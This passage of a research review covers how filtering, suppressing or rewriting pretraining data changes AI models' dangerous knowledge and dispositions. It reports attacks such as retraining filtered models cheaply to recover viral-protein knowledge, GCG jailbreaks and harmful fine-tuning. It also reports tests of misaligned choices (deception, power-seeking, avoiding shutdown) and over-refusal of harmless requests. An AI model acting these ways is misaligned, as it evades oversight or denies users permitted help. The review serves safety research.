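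Only 1.4% of notable biological models that are not language models have safeguards against misuse, compared with 95% of frontier language models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Developers of the Evo models, which read DNA, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) notes that Evo models initially did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in those viruses. But Scale AI, which took part in that research, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

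Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Their widest filter, which also removed close relatives of those proteins, deleted 4.8% of the database. Filtering barely affected predictions about non-viral proteins, but it hurt predictions about viral ones more as the models grew. One test compared the predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

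Most of the drop in performance was on retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, which is one reason larger models can lose more.

#### The cost of undoing the filter

The team then retrained the filtered models on the missing proteins. The 3-billion-parameter model took 12–20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, to match the unfiltered model, at a cost of $47–79. The same calculation gives about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model, and the smallest models recovered for a few cents. Retraining made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than the gain on viral ones.

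The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But if the cost grew only in proportion to size, retraining a model a hundred times as large would cost less than $8,000. How fast the cost grows is uncertain. The fraction of the original training data needed for recovery rose with size in the protein models, but Rathi and Radford found that it fell in language models.

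The team trained each model only once, which makes differences between model sizes less certain. It also trained the models for fewer steps than the original ESM-2 models were trained, and the effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped. None of the team's tests measured whether a model could help someone cause harm.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Besides removing documents about a dangerous subject, developers could use them to push the model away from that subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this with medicine, again as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked the documents in FineWeb-Edu by medical content, removed the top-ranked fifth (measured in tokens), and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the most medical documents, to make the model worse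 at predicting them.

The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers each model needed in later training to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. "Unlearning" means a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
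|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, undoing suppression took about 20 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering alone. Suppression had little effect on general predictions but made the models somewhat worse at biology questions. In the smallest model, suppression also helped without filtering, but combining the two gave a much better balance between resistance to retraining and general ability. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a large unfiltered model might have room to learn medicine from ordinary training despite the suppression.

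Suppression also makes classifier errors more harmful. If the classifier flags a harmless document, filtering only prevents the model from learning from it, whereas suppression trains the model against its contents. At the precision in the opening example, almost all the suppressed text would be harmless, so developers would have to restrict suppression to documents with very high classifier scores.

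Even the biggest of these amounts, 2.09 million tokens, is only 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi therefore show that suppression slows relearning more than filtering alone does, but not that it makes relearning hard.

### Why some results look durable and others fragile

The table compares the retraining in three of these studies. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ computing operations. The figures for the language models are estimates that assume six operations per parameter for each token.

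| What the filter removed | Largest model | Tokens of retraining | Computing (exaFLOPs) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on WMDP-Bio subjects | 6.9 billion | 305 million | about 13 | Partial recovery on questions |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion | up to 1.4 billion | 14–24 | Full recovery in predicting proteins |
| Medical documents | 1 billion | 0.1 million | about 0.0006 | Full recovery in predicting medical papers |
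| Medical documents, with suppression | 1 billion | 2.1 million | about 0.01 | Full recovery in predicting medical papers |

*Deep Ignorance* became known as evidence that filtering is durable, while the protein study concluded the opposite, even though the two studies used similar amounts of computing for retraining. Their conclusions differ because the teams used different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with post-training safeguards, which fail much sooner. Maiwald and colleagues asked what an attacker could afford, and by that standard they consider *Deep Ignorance* fragile too. They estimate that one of its retraining runs would cost about $50 and describe this as enough to reverse the filter. That overstates the result if the retrained models still performed well below the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues reported. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that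 10,000 steps is not a large amount of retraining.

The results of *Deep Ignorance* and the medical experiments probably differ in large part because they measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and layout from few examples, without learning many medical facts. Glarou and Jaggi's results fit this explanation. Their suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than models with filtering alone, long after matching the unfiltered models at predicting papers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the protein models also recovered their ability to predict the effects of mutations.

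#### The data needed for relearning

These price estimates all assume that the attacker already has suitable data. That is mostly true for viral proteins, because scientists publish the sequences in open databases. Data on dangerous technical subjects may be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think a good retraining set could require experts and cost tens of thousands of dollars. That would be hundreds of times the price of the computing.

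This seems the best argument that filtering could be a meaningful barrier in practice, but no one has tested it. The documents that a filter removes from a web crawl were already public, so their scarcity depends on how hard they are to recognize and collect. It is also unclear how good the data has to be. Casper and colleagues list whether data is a real bottleneck among the field's open problems.

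#### How narrow the subject is

Casper and colleagues also suggest that the effects of filtering last longer when it removes a whole field rather than a niche topic. A model that knows most of biology can learn one missing topic quickly because it already has the vocabulary and background, which a model that has never read about biology would need to learn first.

The newer results give this explanation limited support. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their corpus, but their models still caught up at predicting medical papers after very little retraining. In the protein study, models also recovered with little retraining after a filter had removed all viral proteins and their relatives. For models with 650 million parameters, this filter deleted 42 times as many entries as one for human-infecting viruses alone, but it increased the error on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.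 A wider filter may well take more retraining to undo than a narrow one, but breadth alone did not make these filters hard to undo.

#### Learning from related harmless text

A model might also piece together a removed subject from text that the filter kept. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. If such fragments are enough to learn from, a filter that removes whole documents will leave too much in the data. This is consistent with their finding that filtering tokens works better than filtering documents.

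Training on a related subject can also restore some of the ability that filtering removed, even when the new data contains none of the filtered material. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered protein model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its predictions about viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained between the two.

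In the same study, however, removing only some families of viruses made the models worse mainly at those families, and the models did not make up for the loss by learning from the viruses that remained. Skills such as predicting mutations may therefore transfer between subjects more easily than detailed knowledge of particular proteins. Dangerous knowledge in text probably includes both general laboratory methods that a model can learn elsewhere and specific details that it can't.

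So far, larger models have lost more from filtering, whereas we would expect them to lose less if they were reconstructing the missing subject. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few documents that a filter misses, such as the 500 in the opening example. The largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and was weaker than the best models of its size, so the experiments can't rule out a reversal in frontier models.

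### What developers disclose

Accounts of AI safeguards now routinely include filtering out dangerous knowledge. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, includes it among common ways to limit what a model can do. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), from GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, lists it as one of five current safeguards, along with post-training methods, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release.

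Developers publish little about how they filter out dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025. Six mentioned selecting data for safety, but two of these (Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3) gave it no more than three sentences. Only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a dedicated section. Some of the descriptions were about adding examples of safe behavior in later training stages, not removing text from pretraining data. Developers that don't mention filtering may still have done it.

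O'Brien and colleagues found the same lack of detail among frontier developers that had publicly mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data. None explained precisely what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

The missing details make failures hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues cite research in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, and conclude that success may depend on how developers implement it. A weak result could mean that the filter had poor recall, that it targeted too narrow a subject, or that the model learned the subject from text that was correctly kept. To begin to distinguish these explanations, outsiders would need at least the filter's recall on real documents and the amount of text it deleted.

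## What data removal does to refusals and other dispositions

Filtering out virology papers works because a model that has never read them doesn't know what they contain. But dispositions, such as tendencies to refuse requests or be toxic, aren't contained in any particular set of documents. A model also has to recognize a harmful request before it can refuse it, and it may learn to recognize such requests from the text developers want to delete.

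### Whether base models refuse

Developers usually credit post-training with teaching models to refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 post-trained chat models. They found that refusal in each one depends on a single direction, a pattern of internal activity that researchers can erase or strengthen. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga. They also found the direction in base models, but described refusal itself as a behavior models develop only in fine-tuning.

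*Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, disputed this. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted the replies that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests, according to the post's summary, so the base models were responding to something in the harmful requests.

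In two of the three base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, erasing the refusal direction almost eliminated refusals. Strengthening it raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, even when the researchers took the direction from the chat model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen a mechanism that formed during pretraining, at least in these two models.

How often a base model refuses depends heavily on the prompt, because the model is predicting what a character in the text would say next. A comment on the post describes a test of Pythia 12B. When the prompt only labeled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", the model refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, the model refused all of them, though often by claiming that it couldn't do the task.

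#### Where the refusals come from

Results from the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, suggest that base models can learn to refuse from text written by people. Its pretraining data predates ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, often a statement that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to help. The researchers' best guess is that people often write such sentences online when they don't know the answer, which would mean the model learned some of its refusals from those sentences.

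Pages of terms and policies are another likely source of refusals, since many list what a company will not do. Copied chatbot conversations are a newer source. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were trained on later data than LLaMA 1, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. Commenters on the post warned that these base models may have learned from more than ordinary web text. Alibaba, for example, added instruction data and text written by earlier models to the pretraining data of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5. No one appears to have counted how many refusals in a pretraining corpus come from each source.

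Deletion steps would affect these sources differently. Deduplication mostly cuts policy pages. The quality classifier from *DataComp-LM* favors text that resembles conversations with GPT-4, so it probably also favors copied chatbot refusals. A base model trained on the result might refuse as often as before, but sound more like a chatbot than like the locksmith on his forum. This is an inference, and the Pythia test can't settle it because it used only the version trained on deduplicated text.

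### Toxic text can make a model easier to detoxify

In the first large experiments on deleting toxic text, Longpre and colleagues trained models with and without toxicity filters (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023). The filters made models less toxic, but also worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subjects.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether filtering still makes models less toxic after post-training. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, roughly 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained two models at each 4chan share from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points.

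They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering and DPO. Steering finds the direction that represents toxicity in the model's internal activity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. DPO is a common post-training method that uses pairs of replies to train the model toward the better reply in each pair. The team scored the models' writing with Perspective API on two sets of prompts, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (toxic). The last column gives prediction error on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

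| Pretraining text | Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
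| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained only on C4 before any treatment, but less toxic after both received the same treatment.

The fairest comparison is between models whose prediction error rose by about the same amount. Medium steering raised the 4chan model's error slightly less than strong steering raised the C4 model's. With those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the C4 model on the first set of prompts and slightly more toxic on the second. Strong steering of the 4chan model gave the lowest toxicity scores in the table, but it nearly doubled the model's perplexity, so part of that improvement may just be worse writing.

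The DPO result matters more in practice because developers often use methods like DPO. At almost the same prediction error, DPO left the 4chan model much less toxic on both sets of prompts. The pattern was the same after fine-tuning on example conversations, but the 4chan model's advantage was only about two points.

A 4chan share of 10% is far higher than the share of toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues found in Common Crawl, which was roughly 4%. They also found toxic pages in C4, so even the "clean" models were trained on some toxic text. At a 4chan share of 5%, toxicity after DPO was 33.9 and 19.9 on the two sets, so about half of the benefit was already present. The benefit shrank when the share rose beyond 10% to 15%.

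#### Why a clearer idea of toxicity helps

Li, Chen and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They measure the overlap of a feature *i* as

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless feature, such as informal speech. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also moves informal speech by 0.8 units. If the entanglement were 0.3, the side effect would be less than half as large, and developers could push harder before the writing suffered.

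In one experiment, a tiny model with four dimensions and twelve features was trained on sequences of symbols from three repeating patterns. When one pattern was rare in the training data, its features were more entangled than those of the other patterns. Adding more of that pattern reduced the difference.

The evidence from the language models is less direct. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on data with 25% 4chan text. The difference was larger among the most accurate heads, and the steering method uses only the best 30. These results fit the explanation, but the researchers measured entanglement directly only in the tiny model.

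They also attacked their models with GCG, which automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests with the C4 model and 38.5% with the 4chan model. This gap could be due to chance, so the evidence is considerably stronger for toxic writing than for harmful requests.

### What survives when the unsafe examples are gone

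Deleting toxic posts did not eliminate toxicity, since the C4 model still scored 41.4 on the first set of prompts. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what remains after filtering, using models that generate images from written prompts. They trained the models on about 8 million images, varying the fraction that a safety classifier had flagged as unsafe, and tested each model on 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which asked for unsafe images.

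| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (unfiltered) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering helped a little, and the team found no measurable loss of picture quality. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, around 1% of output was unsafe regardless of the training data, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the difference.

The remaining 16.6% might have come from unsafe images that the classifier missed. Friedrich and colleagues therefore used four classifiers and removed every image that any of them flagged, but unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. They suspect the model combines harmless elements into unsafe pictures. A model that has learned to draw a person, a knife and red liquid from different images can presumably draw them together. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with one trained for safety reduced unsafe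 output more than the stricter filter did, to 9.6%.

The experiment also helps show whether learning depends on the share of unsafe images in the data or on the number of times the model sees them. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 26.2% unsafe output in a collection of one million images and 20.6% in a collection of eight million. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so models trained on the smaller collection also saw each image more often. To separate the two effects, the team trained a model with a 0.6% unsafe share for twice as long, which barely changed its unsafe output. Doubling the share instead raised unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points. Share therefore mattered more than exposure count, as it did for the biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiments but not for the planted backdoors.

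Fine-tuning reduced the benefit of filtering. When the team fine-tuned the models on a small set of attractive and entirely safe photographs, all of them produced more unsafe output. Among the models trained on about 8 million images, the rate rose most in the one whose training data had contained no unsafe images, from 16.6% to 25.3%, though that model was still safer than the others.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

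If deletion removes examples a model needs, developers could instead keep the subject matter and change how the text treats it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this for 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and handled them differently by score.

The researchers had a language model rewrite pages scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks or the history. For example, an archive page about postcards of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains. Pages scored 4 and 5 became dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and another politely refuses and gives a reason. The researchers also turned these refusals into articles, which they call moral education.

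All the models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and nearly all of them refused harmful requests afterward. Differences appeared after the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but often weaken refusals when used for fine-tuning. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models complied with after this fine-tuning.

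| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Pages with a score of 0 only | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags and safer decoding as well | 8.4% |

Deletion alone made the models slightly less safe than no intervention. Maini and colleagues think this is because the models never saw unsafe patterns and so never learned how to respond to them. But the filter was also very broad. It removed everything that scored above 0, including sober pages about terrible events, such as the lynching archive, which Mendu and colleagues would call topical rather than toxic. A filter that deleted only pages with scores of 4 or 5 might have had a different effect.

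The paper calls moral education the component with the largest gain, but its own figures show that adding moral education lowered compliance by 5.1 points and adding refusals lowered it by 8.5. The team added the components in a fixed order, so moral education might have had a larger effect if it had come first. The moral education articles also came from the same refusals, so the experiment can't separate the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of reading the refusals again in another form.

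The system in the last row of the table changes how the model generates text. During pretraining, the team scattered a special warning tag through unsafe passages. When the finished model generates text, a program called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and picks the likeliest of the rest. This requires training the model on tagged unsafe text, so the safest system in the study depended on keeping some of the text that a filter would delete.

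#### Over-refusal

A model that has read thousands of refusals may also refuse harmless requests. In their introduction, Maini and colleagues acknowledge a modest loss of helpfulness, but they found none in their test on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up study by Sam, Goyal and colleagues, suggests that the decoding method may explain the difference. They tested similar models on everyday requests. Models trained on the safety text from early in pretraining complied slightly more often with ordinary decoding, but refused somewhat more often with SafeBeam. The refusal dialogues therefore don't appear to be the problem at this scale, though both tests used small models and a language model as the judge.

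#### When to add the safety text

Sam and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether timing matters. They trained each model on 600 billion tokens and added the rewritten pages and refusals to the safe text at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

With ordinary decoding, base models that were first trained on the safety text 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, and those never trained on it were the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% gave the best result. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was generally better, probably because the model then has longer to learn to connect the tag with unsafe content, but models with a delayed start resisted GCG attacks better.

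A later start also means the model reads less safety text in total, so timing and amount change together. But amount alone doesn't explain the results, because the models that started at the beginning read the most safety text and were not the safest under ordinary decoding. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety, but they did not test this.

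Their capability results suggest that deleting pages may reduce factual recall. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the model trained on rewritten pages from the start scored 12.7%, and the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. The models' averages over seven benchmarks were much closer, at 37.2% and 36.1%. The quality of the rewritten text may explain some of the difference on TriviaQA, but some could come from losing facts that appeared only on the deleted pages.

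#### Safety labels between sentences

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, left the pretraining text as it was and inserted a label after each segment of up to about 100 words. A small classifier marked each segment safe or unsafe and named the type of any harm. The text ended after an unsafe label. A model trained this way produces the same labels as it writes and stops when it labels its own text unsafe.

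The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. To see what labels in pretraining contributed, it also trained a model with labels only in post-training. That model caught 80% of unsafe replies. The model trained with labels from pretraining onward caught 91%, with slightly more false alarms.

Resistance to fine-tuning depends on who controls the process. Li, Tang and colleagues assumed a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, mixes in a few safety examples and makes the model begin each reply with a safety label. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised compliance with harmful requests to only 7% under these conditions, but to 79.5% without them, as with an open-weight model. The model from *Safety Pretraining* also exceeded 75% compliance when fine-tuned on harmful examples, so its resistance to fine-tuning on mathematics doesn't extend to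 a deliberate attack.

The same team built an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects to test whether a model trained only on safe text can still become unsafe. Safe text may state that a drug causes heart failure, as a leaflet would, or tell someone which drug produces a harmless effect they want. Text counts as harmful only if it tells someone who wants to cause heart failure which drug to use.

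Deleting all the harmful text did not prevent the model from giving harmful answers. It gave harmful answers 31% of the time when an attacker supplied the first word or tag of the reply, and 43% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. The model had learned the facts from the leaflets, and the harmless questions had taught it how to reverse a fact. Rewriting the harmful text as warnings instead of deleting it led to higher rates of 43% and 62%. Deleting both the harmful text and the unsafe effects in the leaflets brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. With the inserted labels, the rates were 8% and 2%, with no loss of accuracy.

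### Adding good examples of AI behavior

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied whether a model acts against its developers' intentions when given the chance. They suspected that models pick up this disposition from stories and articles about misbehaving AI. To test this, they trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each.

The first model was trained on unfiltered text. For the second, a word-based filter removed text about AI, flagging 9.3% of documents in the main stage and 7.9% in the last stage. The third and fourth were trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

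The team then asked each base model to choose between two actions in scenarios about deception, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers or the current model. The team drew questions from articles and textbooks, but wrote synthetic documents only about situations similar to those in the article questions.

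| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing between two options gives 50%, so the unfiltered model and the model with added bad examples both had almost no preference between the good and bad actions. Adding good examples produced a strong preference for the good action, even on questions without matching documents.

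Deletion had less effect, probably because it removed good and bad examples together. To use invented numbers, suppose that stories about how AI behaves under pressure make up 0.1% of a corpus, and half of them are favorable. If a filter removes 95% of all such stories, half of the remaining ones are still favorable. If developers instead add favorable stories equal to 1% of the corpus, about 95% of the stories are favorable. Deletion can at most reduce a kind of text to zero, so it can't supply what the model needed here, which was evidence about what a good AI would do.

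The effect persisted after post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one. Citing the 4chan experiment, Tice and colleagues suggest that bad examples may make a behavior easier for post-training to target.

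Adding the good examples only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit, and the average score across seven capability benchmarks fell by at most four points. The main weakness is that the models were tested on choosing the right option in a short written scenario, which is easier than behaving well in a long task with real tools. The synthetic documents also closely resemble the test scenarios.

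### Refusing questions about a deleted subject

If a model knows nothing about a subject, it may not be able to tell which questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this on the models they had trained without medical text. They fine-tuned chat versions with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse consumer health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

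The model trained with token removal, which hides medical words, refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with masking, which leaves those words readable, made slightly fewer correct refusals than the unfiltered model. The model trained without medical documents did worst, because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

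Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes refusal easy because the model only has to detect words in a question that it has never learned. Toxicity is different because insults use ordinary words in a hostile way, so the model can't rely on unfamiliar vocabulary and must have been trained on examples. Document filtering may fall between the two, since medical words still appear here and there in the remaining documents and are therefore partly familiar to the model. This last point is an inference that they did not test.

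The filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects, but they were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Developers could therefore teach such a model to refuse all questions about a deleted subject, but probably not to refuse only the dangerous ones. A model that refuses unfamiliar subjects might also refuse harmless questions about other subjects that its training data happened not to cover.

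### Does deletion work only for knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data, which removed knowledge of dangerous biology. They proposed that deleting data works for precise knowledge but not for dispositions such as toxicity or compliance. Results so far only partly support this.

| Deleted text | Effect of deletion on its own | Fits the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology relevant to weapons | Model knew less, and retraining only partly restored it | Yes |
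| Harmful advice about invented drugs | Model could still work out much of it | No |
| 4chan posts | Base model less toxic, but harder to detoxify | Partly |
| All but the safest web pages | More compliance with harmful requests | Yes |
| Text about AI | Fewer misaligned choices | No |
| Unsafe images | Slightly less unsafe output | Partly |
| Medical text | Refusal training worked better or worse, depending on the method | Unclear |

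The drug experiment gives reason for caution about the first half of the hypothesis. Deleting data removes a piece of knowledge only if the model can't reconstruct it from what remains. An obscure laboratory protocol is probably harder to reconstruct than a fact that is also widely printed on leaflets.

Deleting text weakened harmful dispositions in several base models but didn't eliminate them. Toxicity, unsafe images and misaligned choices all fell but remained well above zero, whereas the biology models fell to chance on the stricter of their knowledge tests. Models can still produce insults and violent pictures after developers have deleted every example they can find, because these consist of ordinary words and visual elements.

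The image study compared types of harm within the same models, and its results support this explanation. Nudity and sexual content, which depend on knowing what something looks like, responded most strongly to the share of unsafe images, while hate and self-harm, which depend more on how a scene is put together, showed no clear relationship. An image generator also has no habit of refusing, so much of the output classified as unsafe in the study is closer to knowledge than to a disposition.

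It may be more useful to distinguish behaviors by whether they require the model to recognize the deleted content. Deletion has little downside when the goal is for the model not to know a protocol, because that requires no recognition. But a model has to recognize insults to avoid them and harmful requests to decline them, and in those cases deletion made later safety training less effective or less durable. Text about AI seems to be an exception because the model was using it as a description of how it should behave, and removing a bad description helped somewhat even without a good one to replace it.

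The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. The biology filter removed less than a tenth of the documents, while the one in *Safety Pretraining* removed every page with any hint of risk, so how much each filter removed could explain part of the contrast. Most of the models in the refusal experiments had fewer than two billion parameters, and a larger model might learn to recognize harmful requests from far fewer examples. None of these studies measured both knowledge of dangerous biology and refusal to answer questions about it after the same deletion. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could do this by training both to refuse such questions and comparing them.

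## Measuring and correcting changes in rare behaviors

Rare behaviors are hard to compare between a model trained with some text and one trained without it. Most tests are too small to show a difference, and part of any difference they do show comes from chance in training.

### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails on each response with probability p, the chance that n independent responses contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n responses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 10,000 responses without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

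*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight safety benchmarks, the largest of which has 2,100 items. The table shows how often a model with a given failure rate would show no failures. The 520-prompt test is the same size as AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
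| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Existing benchmarks can therefore provide some useful information about failures that happen once in a hundred responses, but almost none about those that happen once in ten thousand.

Many evaluations also take only one response per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the most likely token at every step, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the team drew 10,000 random responses to each. Qwen 2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, a difference that could not be seen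 from the single responses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for 18–28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, responses switched between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance when only the sampling settings changed.

### Detecting a doubling

Suppose a deletion step doubles a model's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ with the usual 5% significance test, developers need about

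n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

responses from each model. Here that is 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000. Developers would expect 24 failures from one model and 47 from the other, and with fewer responses chance could easily produce such a gap. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% would take only about 2,300 responses per model.

The formula assumes independent responses, but failures usually cluster on certain prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand makes the model fail 10% of the time and the rest never do. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000. If developers draw 100 responses to each of 2,350 prompts, nearly all the information about failures comes from two or three prompts, and there is a 10% chance that the set contains no such prompt at all. Kaur gives the standard correction:

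effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. In this example ρ is about 0.1, so the 235,000 responses are worth about 21,600 independent ones. Giving both models the same prompts recovers some of the loss, but only if the same prompts trouble both.

### Variation between training runs

Sampling more responses gives a more precise measurement of one model. But that model is one random outcome of its training recipe, since each run starts from different random parameters and processes the data in a different order.

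Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much the data recipe and run-to-run variation each affect refusals. They used billion-parameter base models from 25 data recipes, which differed in source, filtering and deduplication, with three pretraining runs per recipe. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. The recipe explained about half (49%) of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse adversarial prompts. The pretraining run explained 32% and the safety training run 19%, though all three figures are rough.

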